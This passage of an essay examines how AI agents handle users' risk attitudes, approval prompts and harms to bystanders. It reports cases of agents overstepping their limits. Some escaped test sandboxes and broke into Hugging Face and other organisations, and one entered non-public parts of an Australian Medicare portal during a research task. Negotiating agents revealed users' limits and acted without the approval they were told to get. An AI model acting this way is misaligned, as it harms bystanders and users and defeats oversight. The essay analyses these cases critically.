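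Instructions about risk can also change choices they shouldn't affect. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) reports a test with auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Whatever her attitude to risk, a bidder's best bid is what the item is worth to her, because a lower bid may lose her a bargain and a higher one may make her overpay. Models told to be risk-averse underbid by 4.71 on average, compared with 2.67 without the instruction. When told to seek risk, Claude overbid by 8.40. A user who asked for a cautious agent could therefore lose auctions without being any safer.

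"Be cautious" is also vague, so Wang and colleagues tried to match models to exact targets. Each target was a utility function, a formula for how much each sum of money counts in a choice. Under one of the cautious targets, a coin toss between $100 and $200 is worth about $141, while under a bold one it is worth about $179. Someone offered $160 for certain instead of the toss would therefore accept it if they followed the cautious target, but not if they followed the bold one. The researchers used each target to answer many questions about gambles and then tested whether a model could learn to give the same answers.

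Including up to 40 of the target's answers in the model's instructions didn't help. Further training did, and the researchers compared two kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the target's answers. In direct preference optimisation, it trains on pairs of answers and learns to make the target's choice more likely, and the rejected one less likely, than they were in the original model. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the shares of new questions on which the model agreed with the target were:

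| Target | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately cautious | 83.4% | 92.2% | 94.3% |
| Strongly cautious | 68.0% | 90.9% | 98.6% |
| Risk-seeking | 92.3% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| Weighs losses more than twice as heavily as gains | 85.2% | 92.6% | 94.7% |

The best possible score is below 100% because the targets choose partly at random, as people do. Preference optimisation did better than supervised fine-tuning in 32 of the 36 combinations of model and target.

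These scores may make the match look closer than it is, because people with different attitudes to risk would answer some questions the same way. Wang and colleagues give the example of a choice between a coin toss for $100 or $200 and a gamble with a 60% chance of $120 and a 40% chance of $140. The cautious and bold targets would both choose the coin toss, so a correct answer reveals little about which of them the model has learned to follow. A utility function for money also doesn't capture why someone chooses as she does, so the two coffee drinkers who chose alike for different reasons would get the same agent.

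Training on gambles also had less effect on other kinds of risk. When Wang and colleagues gave the retrained models a broader questionnaire, the models' answers differed most on financial risks and much less on health, leisure, social and ethical ones. A developer therefore can't assume that an agent trained to be cautious with gambles will also be cautious when planning a holiday.

Fully retraining a model for every user can also be expensive and hard to scale, as *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) points out. A company could more easily train a few versions and match each user to one, but it would still need to know which version suits her.

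### Finding out what the user would risk

An agent has to infer its user's attitude to risk from what she tells it or from how she chooses. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare several ways of doing so.

The agent could ask its user about her past behaviour, such as how early she usually gets to the airport and how often she has missed a flight. But people forget what their other options were, remember bad or surprising events better than ordinary ones, and like to present themselves well. Asking how willing she is to take risks in general seems to work better. In a survey of about 22,000 Germans by Dohmen and colleagues, people's answers to this question gave a fairly reliable estimate of their overall attitude to risk. Facts such as whether they smoked and how many traffic offences they had committed also helped to predict their choices in experiments with real money.

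A price list, like Holt and Laury's ten choices between gambles, is more exact. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that a travel assistant could offer a choice like this:

- Long layover: a 40% chance of a 14-hour journey and a 60% chance of a 16-hour one
- Short layover: a 40% chance of an 8-hour journey and a 60% chance of a 20-hour one

Both journeys take 15.2 hours on average, so a traveller who minds every hour equally and prefers the long layover is risk-averse. To find out how risk-averse she is, the assistant can raise the chance of the 8-hour journey until she switches to the short layover. If she uses Buchak's formula with the risk function p², she will switch when that chance reaches 60%. But she might refuse the short layover because a 20-hour journey would make her miss a wedding. The assistant would then mistake her concern about the wedding for risk aversion, and might book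 her next holiday too cautiously.

Price lists are tiring to complete, and the order of the rows may influence the answers. The agent could instead ask about randomly chosen pairs of gambles. Each question is easy, but the agent needs many answers to estimate the user's attitude. Or it could ask her to pick from a short menu. Dohmen and colleagues asked people to imagine winning €100,000 and to decide how much of it to put into an investment that was equally likely to double or halve. This takes one answer, though it covers only one kind of gamble.

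These methods often give different results. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that people are more cautious when they sell a gamble than when they buy one, and that they respond differently when they choose between two gambles than when they put a price on each. Their answers also depend on the size of the prizes, how likely the prizes are and whether the question is worded in terms of gains or losses. A maker can't simply convert one method's results into another's, because the methods also rank people differently by how cautious they are. Someone who appears bold on a price list may appear cautious under another method.

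One possible explanation is that people work out their attitude to risk when somebody asks, using whatever the question makes noticeable, rather than recalling a fixed number that every method could measure. Attitudes also differ between areas of life. A woman might arrive at the airport at the last minute but keep her savings in the bank. Dohmen and colleagues found that a single underlying trait could explain only about 60% of the variation in people's willingness to take risks.

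Holt and Laury's results suggest that people making imaginary choices underestimate how much they would avoid risk if large prizes were real. Researchers can give people a real stake by paying out on one of their choices, picked at random. An AI agent that asks set-up questions probably won't pay anything, so its user may ask for a bold strategy that she would regret once her own savings were at risk.

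An agent can avoid this problem by observing what she does, and an investment agent could study her past trades. But a record of trades doesn't show which alternatives she considered. If she bought a volatile share because a friend mentioned it, the agent might conclude that she had considered and rejected hundreds of safer ones. And if she dislikes how she has been investing, her record shows an attitude that she doesn't endorse.

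Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend aiming for less precision. An agent could ask its user to rate her willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, then use her answer to place her in a broad class and offer her a ready-made version of itself for that class. It could later ask how satisfied she was with its decisions and adjust. This seems sensible because a rough estimate that she can correct is better than an exact one based on questions she didn't take seriously. It seems especially so if the agent asks separately about money, travel and health.

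### Does the agent keep to its limits?

A user can state exactly what she will accept, but the agent still has to act on it. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested whether agents do so with SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a set of 1,764 simulated negotiations about things like refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. A simple program plays the user and gives the agent two limits. For example, in a dispute over an internet bill, the agent might be allowed to accept a credit of $180 or more, required to ask the user about anything between $145 and $180, and forbidden to accept less than $145. Limits like these partly reflect attitudes to risk, since a cautious user may set a low minimum to avoid losing the deal.

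Liu counted a negotiation as a faithful success if the agent reached the right outcome while staying within the user's limits, getting any required approval and keeping her secrets. Across 17 publicly downloadable models, the success rate ranged from 6% to 75%. A careful program with fixed rules succeeded 92% of the time. Many of the models' failures looked like successes because they ended in a deal. The models breached at least one of these duties in 48% of the 13,755 agreements they reached.

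Models often kept to the user's minimum but told the other side what it was. In one dispute, a model demanded a credit of $165 but added that its client would file a complaint if she got less than $145. The company then settled for exactly $145. Depending on the model, this happened in 2–80% of negotiations. In 2–23%, the model accepted an offer or shared a document without asking the user first, although she had told it to. In some negotiations the user tightened her limit partway through, and 13% of the agreements that followed met only the old limit, so a user who becomes more cautious can't rely on such an agent to adjust.

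Liu tested remedies on one of the models. Adding a checklist of the model's duties to its instructions made no significant difference. Separate code that blocked unauthorised actions prevented nearly all unauthorised agreements. This supports Desai and Riedl's proposal to build limits into the systems that agents use. But the code didn't read the model's messages, so the model could still reveal the user's minimum.

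These results probably make the best current agents look worse than they are. Liu tested no leading commercial models and turned off or limited the models' reasoning. The simulated opponents also exploited every disclosure more aggressively than present AI negotiators usually do. The test measures obedience more than judgement, and an agent could respect every limit and still take more risk than its user would like.

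### Asking before acting

An agent can ask its user when it's unclear what she would accept. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, which describes a web-browsing agent, lists confirmation requests before critical actions and refusals of high-risk tasks among the agent's safeguards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a later agent's safeguards as an expansion of Operator's. According to The Decoder, this later agent needed the user's explicit confirmation before any high-impact action and extra supervision when it sent emails, and OpenAI blocked it from making risky transactions such as bank transfers.

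Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that these requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mboizi (2026), in *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users*, reports that Anthropic decided to replace most of them with automatic checks for Pro, Max and Team customers from 14 August 2026.

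Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users had been approving 97% of requests. They may still have been reading them, because Anthropic accepts that most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands, which a careful user would also approve.

A test with dangerous commands is better evidence. Hyrax, a software blog, reports that people in Anthropic's test stopped only 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Judging the classifier also requires knowing how many harmless commands it stopped, since blocking everything would catch every dangerous one. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that work longer without interruption. But the decline within a session is what one would expect if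 people tired of the requests.

Reports from users support this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents involving AI agents and people's files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in one session. In 31 cases, some of them among the 80, the request didn't make clear what the user was approving. For example, a request to run a program's set-up file looks routine, but the file can contain any instructions, so reading the request carefully wouldn't help much.

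People who approve actions automatically may still be supervising their agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have stopped checking each step to watch the work as a whole. Hyrax also reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them before it started work, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may have read the plans more carefully, or the plans may have been wrong more often.

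Automatic checks don't match an agent to its user's attitude to risk. A classifier can detect that deleting a folder is dangerous, but not whether this user would accept a small chance of losing it to finish the job tonight. Its decisions reflect the level of caution its maker set. If she turns off approval requests altogether, she gives the agent the same open-ended permission that the aunt gave her nephew.

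An agent could ask fewer and more useful questions by asking only when the right choice depends on its user's attitude to risk. Suppose the travel assistant knows that its user is somewhere between risk-neutral and as cautious as the risk function p² implies. A risk-neutral traveller would take the short layover if the chance of an 8-hour journey was above 40%, and the most cautious traveller in that range would take it only above 60%. The assistant can therefore book the long layover below 40% and the short one above 60% without asking. If the chance is 50%, it should tell her that the journey with the short layover is equally likely to take 8 or 20 hours and the one with the long layover will take between 14 and 16, then let her choose.

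## May AI developers and users put people at risk who never agreed?

A traveller who tells her AI agent what risks she will accept can't accept risks on behalf of strangers. In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally put strangers at risk during a harmless-sounding research task. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’* reports that the agent was looking for public data on government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. When it couldn't get the data in the ordinary way, it got into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to the AI Incident Database, Australian officials said the agent opened public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, but they knew of no personal Medicare information that it had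 accessed.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. After OpenAI (2026) published a notice about this on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and disclosed on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that the earliest incident was in April, and that the models wrongly assumed they were still in a simulation.

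Any one test was unlikely to harm an outsider. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company found the three incidents among more than 141,000 test runs, which is at most one incident for every 47,000 runs. At that rate, another 100,000 runs would have about an 88% chance of causing at least one more. An engineer can therefore reasonably expect a single test to cause no harm, but the company can't expect that of all its tests together. The risk was probably higher in the tests that could reach the internet. Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity tests once it noticed the problem.

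Some of these bystanders didn't know they were at risk. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that an Australian minister released in November. The agent entered the portal on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but it didn't tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tips from the public. The agency's staff noticed the email the next day.

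Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it should have told those affected much sooner. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might never have become known without the email. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

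If the agent read no patient's records, most Australians suffered no obvious harm. But they were in much the same position as Ms. Carrion, the janitor whose employers sent her to clean rooms without telling her they were infected. Other people decided how much danger they would face and whether they would hear about it.

### Safer streets without permission

Driverless taxis also endanger strangers without asking them, but they have a better record. In a peer-reviewed study published in 2025, researchers at Waymo, which runs such taxis in several American cities, compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with estimates for human drivers on similar roads. The driverless cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. Independent checks would be welcome because the researchers work for the company, but these differences are very large. The comparison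 is less informative about deaths. American traffic kills a little over one person per 100 million miles, so one would expect fewer than one death over this distance even with human drivers.

A pedestrian is probably safer when a driverless taxi replaces a car with a human driver, but Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) suggest in *Ethical risk for AI* that she could still object to who makes the decisions. A passenger has chosen to ride, and the company has to answer to her. A pedestrian can't stop the company from using her streets, except by campaigning for a ban, and the company decides, within traffic law, how its cars behave around her. Douglas and his co-authors call this domination, following Maheshwari and Nyholm.

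A pedestrian can't stop human drivers from using her streets either, and she depends on the judgement of every one who passes. With driverless cars, one company makes the same decision for a whole fleet. That gives the company more power than any driver has, but also makes it easier to control. A city that finds a fault in the cars can require the company to correct all of them, which it could never do with human drivers. I think the pedestrian has little ground for refusing a change that makes her much safer, but she still has a good claim to a say in how the cars behave around her.

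She would have a stronger objection if her own risk rose while the average fell. Suppose driverless cars reduce the yearly risk of injury from 10 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000 for most pedestrians, but raise it to 20 in 100,000 for the 5% who use wheelchairs, because the cars are bad at recognising them. The average risk still falls, from 10 to 2.9 in 100,000. A company that published only the average could truthfully say that its cars were safer for pedestrians, even though they doubled the risk for wheelchair users, who had never agreed to it. The benefit also depends on what the taxis replace. If their passengers would otherwise have taken the train, the taxis put more cars on the road and may increase the danger to everyone else.

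### Is it a fair exchange?

Under Hansson's test, people may expose others to risk as part of a fair system of exchange that benefits those at risk. Ordinary driving passes fairly easily because most people both impose the risk and bear it. Driverless taxis are less reciprocal because pedestrians don't run taxi fleets, but pedestrians can ride in the taxis and may already be safer because of them. Services Australia gets no comparable return. It doesn't send AI agents into OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI would be unlikely to accept an arrangement that allowed it to.

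Douglas and colleagues use a scheme from the philosopher Jonathan Wolff that sorts risks by who decides on them, who benefits and who bears them. When one party decides and benefits while another bears the risk, the decision-maker has less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard. AI developers could reply that everybody benefits from cybersecurity tests, because nobody can guard against a dangerous ability that nobody has measured. That is a good reason to run tests but a poor one to let them reach outsiders, because closed test environments exist so that researchers can learn what a model can do without endangering anyone else. The reply also doesn't cover the agent that entered the Medicare portal, which was doing ordinary research, not a cybersecurity test.

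The developers could also have found willing participants for more realistic tests. Companies often hire people to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, so a developer can ask for permission to let its agents try. If one company refused, the developer could ask another, so a single refusal wouldn't stop the research as it might stop a factory or a road. Asking for permission wouldn't have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not selected it as a target. If a developer can't predict whom its agents might harm, it can't ask those people for consent, so it has to keep the agents contained.

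Developers can repair some of the damage by paying for an investigation and helping to close the security gap that an agent used, but they can't undo the disclosure of a confidential file. Companies sometimes accept such costs for their customers. Douglas and colleagues mention Microsoft's commitment to pay the legal costs of people who use certain of its AI tools and are found to have infringed copyright. Bystanders need a promise like this more than customers do, because they have no contract to rely on. Kwon advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites. This is sensible because criminals could use AI agents to attack them, but it leaves the people at risk paying for some of the precautions.

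The two cases differ most in public approval. Regulators decide whether driverless cars may use public roads, and voters can at least complain to the politicians who oversee them. Nobody accountable to Australians approved the agent's research, and their government learned about it from an email. The government is considering a rule that would require companies to report AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. It is also planning AI safety legislation for 2027. Compulsory reporting would help people limit the damage from a breach but wouldn't give them a say in the risks that led to it.

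Users can impose risks on bystanders too. A user who asks for a bold AI agent is entitled to let it gamble with her own savings or travel plans, but not with other people's safety or private files. Developers should therefore apply her risk setting only to losses that fall on her, and keep the agent's limits on endangering others the same at every setting.

### Does everyone have to agree?

Some people fear that advanced AI could endanger everyone at once, whereas a developer can confine a test and a city can ban a taxi company. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on such dangers, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. They wanted the ban to last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence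 safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to assess 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years to late 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. On average, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments took no further precautions. The highest figures in the summary of the worst risks include 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competition between developers. With practical precautions, the experts still gave five risks a chance above 10%, and all 24 a chance above 5%.

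These numbers need careful reading because they cover very different disasters. Saeri and colleagues counted an event as a catastrophe if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at over $10 million, which makes $100 billion equivalent to fewer than 10,000 deaths. The risks also overlap, because the same cyberattack could count under several headings. If the 24 risks were independent, a 5% chance of catastrophe from each would imply about a 71% chance of at least one in five years, even with precautions. Most of the experts probably don't believe that. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies.

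The experts also judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable, but gave most of the responsibility for reducing the risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. This finding depends less on exact probabilities. Douglas and colleagues describe people in the public's position as being at "ethical risk", meaning that they depend on a decision-maker who could wrong or harm them by neglecting his responsibilities. They think this dependence need not amount to domination if effective rules limit what the decision-maker can do and he has to answer to the people he endangers.

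A disaster that killed everyone would kill AI developers too. Sharing that danger gives them a reason to be careful, but it doesn't give them the same attitude to risk as everyone else. A captain who sails into a storm shares his passengers' danger, but he may still be much bolder than they are, and he may get the fame and most of the money if the voyage succeeds.

One reply to the demand for public consent is that no technology, including electricity and cars, has ever had everyone's agreement. This is a good argument against giving each person a veto, but the *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for strong public support, which is much less demanding. The comparison with earlier technologies is also limited, because people could learn from car crashes and introduce seat belts and speed limits, but they can't learn this way from a disaster that leaves nobody to change the rules.

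Another reply is that elected governments can decide for their citizens, and they do have a better claim to do so than companies. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that American voters can remove a president who takes more risks than they like, and that other elected bodies can restrain him. They worry that AI systems will face much less democratic oversight, and that a few companies may in effect make decisions that millions of people used to make separately. They add that the public needs to know what decisions others make on its behalf, and why, to judge whether it would agree to them.

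But a government can give this kind of approval only if it considers the question. If a parliament has passed no law on a danger because it hasn't discussed it, its silence is no more consent than a pedestrian's walk along a road is. The danger may also reach other countries. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote would leave out most of the people at risk. An agreement between many governments would be better, though children would still have no vote, and a majority would still choose the level of risk for a more cautious minority.

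A developer may also argue that if he stops, a less careful rival will build the same system. This can be a real reason to continue if his involvement would make the outcome safer. But every developer can make the same argument, and each can then treat most of the danger as something the others would create anyway. Developers who create a danger together can't each excuse their part by pointing to the others, particularly if they could agree to slow down.

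### The people who can't wait

The strongest objection to a ban is that people may also die because of the delay. Suppose faster AI research would save a million people a year by finding new treatments, but a year's delay would give researchers time to reduce the chance of a disaster that kills all eight billion of us. Counting only people alive now, the delay saves more lives on average if it reduces that chance by more than 1 in 8,000. Nobody knows whether it would. If researchers learned nothing useful in that year, a million people would die for no benefit.

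This average also hides a conflict between people. Suppose a woman will die of an illness within the year unless a cure is found, and faster research has a 5% chance of finding one in time. If survival is all that matters to her, she should oppose the delay unless it reduces the chance of disaster by at least five percentage points. Her healthy neighbour might support the delay for a reduction of one in 100,000. They could agree about every probability and have the same attitude to risk, and still disagree because they have different amounts to gain from faster research. Telling a developer to be cautious on the public's behalf doesn't settle whether to delay, because the worst outcome for the sick woman is death, whether from her illness or from a disaster.

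People who emphasise consent can answer that the two women have different claims against the developer. Illness already threatens the sick woman, and the developer may be able to help her. The neighbour would face no danger from the developer if he did nothing. Similarly, the daughter who speeds to get her father to hospital has good reason to hurry, but his need doesn't entitle her to impose unlimited danger on the people at the crossings.

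This makes it harder to justify the risk to the neighbour, but not impossible. We let ambulances break speed limits, under public rules about who may drive them and how. A government that banned the research would also owe the sick woman an explanation, because it would be stopping people who were trying to help her. It seems right to require more public control when a risk is larger and the harm is harder to undo. A company can reasonably release a slightly better translation program without consulting anyone outside it. But if it thinks its next system has even a small chance of killing everyone, its own judgement that the benefits are worth the risk isn't enough to justify going ahead.

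### Who was careless?

The Hugging Face incident may involve both negligence and recklessness, depending on what particular people knew at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), drawing on OpenAI's own technical report, says the company missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from their test environments. This looks like negligence if staff should have noticed those signs and didn't, and like recklessness if someone understood them and let the tests continue without better precautions.

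The standard also rises as people learn what can go wrong. Before July 2026, a developer might have said that it hadn't expected its agents to leave a test environment and enter another company's systems, but a developer that runs the same kind of test today with the same weak barriers can no longer say that.

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss a crash in March 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian at night. Rafaela Vasquez, a test driver, was behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Early reports suggested she had been watching a video on her phone. She says she was only listening to it, and was looking at a work phone because the company had told her to monitor its messages. Uber says she was supposed to do that only when she wasn't driving.

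Vasquez also believed that an automatic braking system was on, but Uber had disabled it. The car detected something ahead 5.6 seconds before the crash but kept reclassifying it, and sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. American safety investigators named her distraction as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's safety culture and found that the automatic braking system would probably have prevented the crash. Vasquez was the only person prosecutors charged, and she pleaded guilty to a lesser offence than negligent homicide.

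Vasquez had driven the route more than 70 times, and people who watch a machine work well for hours tend to stop watching closely. Clatterbuck and colleagues think that Uber, unlike Vasquez, should have known this. A second employee in the car could have handled the messages, but would have cost more. Putting a person in charge of an AI system for a fifth of a second gives the company someone to blame but makes no one safer. A user who has to approve her AI agent's plans at the last second could end up in the same position as Vasquez.

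### When luck decides who did harm

If two companies run the same test behind the same weak barriers, one company's agent might escape and publish thousands of medical records while the other's never finds the gap. Most people would blame the first company more, although both were equally careless. Philosophers call it moral luck when our judgement of someone depends partly on things outside their control.

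We can separate blame from the duty to pay. If we judge the companies by the risks they took, they deserve the same criticism. But only one set of patients needs compensation, and it seems fair for the company that harmed them to pay before anyone else does. Developers could share the cost of bad luck by paying into a common fund. If 100 companies each had a 1% chance per year of causing $50 million of damage, each would pay $500,000 a year. Charging them all the same would reward careless companies, so the payments should depend on the risk each company takes, as insurance premiums do.

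If the Medicare agent reached no patient's records, OpenAI was lucky and owes less compensation. That luck does not change whether the company should have prevented the breach or how quickly it should have told Services Australia.

### Is there a gap in responsibility?

Some philosophers think AI systems can cause harm for which nobody is responsible, because the developers who train a system can't predict everything it will do and the system itself can't deserve blame. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said its models had no malicious intent and acted only to solve the test. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the breach said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. If nobody at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face, and the agent can't be guilty of anything, it may seem that nobody is to blame.

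Douglas and colleagues, drawing on work by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, explain that this worry combines four different gaps:

- **Culpability:** nobody deserves blame for what the system did.
- **Moral accountability:** someone who relied on the system can't explain its decision to another person.
- **Public accountability:** an official who relied on it can't explain its decision to the public.
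- **Active responsibility:** developers or users don't know their duties to the people they might harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil them.

With better records of what an agent did, a company might be able to explain a breach but still not show that anyone was at fault. Training staff in their duties could prevent further breaches, but it wouldn't settle who was to blame for one that had already happened.

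Douglas and colleagues also distinguish being accountable from being blameworthy. If a driverless taxi hits a pedestrian, its developer has to explain what happened. The developer is also to blame if it could reasonably have foreseen the circumstances and didn't use effective means of preventing the crash. Sometimes, then, nobody will be to blame, which can also happen without AI. If a healthy driver has a stroke and hits a cyclist, we don't conclude that our idea of responsibility has a gap.

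The gap is also smaller than it looks because a developer can be responsible for the results of an action without having predicted it. A tiger's owner can't know whom it will bite, but he knows it could bite someone if he doesn't cage it. A developer can take similar precautions because it decides which systems its agents can reach, who monitors them and when to stop them. A company that runs 100,000 tests may be unable to predict which one will go wrong, but it can foresee that one could.

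Sweeney (2023), in *Avatars as Proxies*, imagines that Bill sends John to vote for him at a council meeting, where John picks a fight. The vote counts as Bill's, so he is responsible for its consequences, but the fight doesn't count as his because he only authorised John to vote. By the same reasoning, a user who asks an AI agent for some statistics isn't responsible if it breaks into a government computer to get them, unless she knew it was likely to do so or told it to get them by any means necessary.

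But the limits of what a user has authorised are often less clear. Sweeney worries about proxies that must act without knowing what the person they represent would do. If people treat an AI agent's choices as its user's own, the user may have to answer for things she would never have done. The company that built the agent usually knows more about how it behaves when its instructions don't cover a situation, so it should bear more of the responsibility in those cases.

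### What happened when a customer sued

Courts have only begun to decide such questions, and *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) is an early case. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada then refused the refund because, according to another page of its website, customers couldn't claim the discount after they had travelled.

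The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, took Air Canada's denial of liability to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this idea because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

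The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned wrong information a company gave its own customer. A bystander isn't the developer's customer, so she may first have to persuade a court that the developer owed her a duty of care. But the tribunal's main point applies to her as well. A company that chooses to use an AI system shouldn't be able to avoid responsibility by treating the system as a separate party. Mexico Business News quotes Anthropic as saying it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", although an outside partner was also involved in its tests.

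A bystander may have more trouble than Moffatt did discovering that she has a claim. Moffatt knew what the chatbot had said and how much the ticket had cost. Someone whose private file an AI agent has opened may never find out unless the developer tells her, and the developer may be reluctant to do so if it expects her to sue. A legal duty to report such incidents promptly would therefore help her more than a right to compensation she doesn't know she has.
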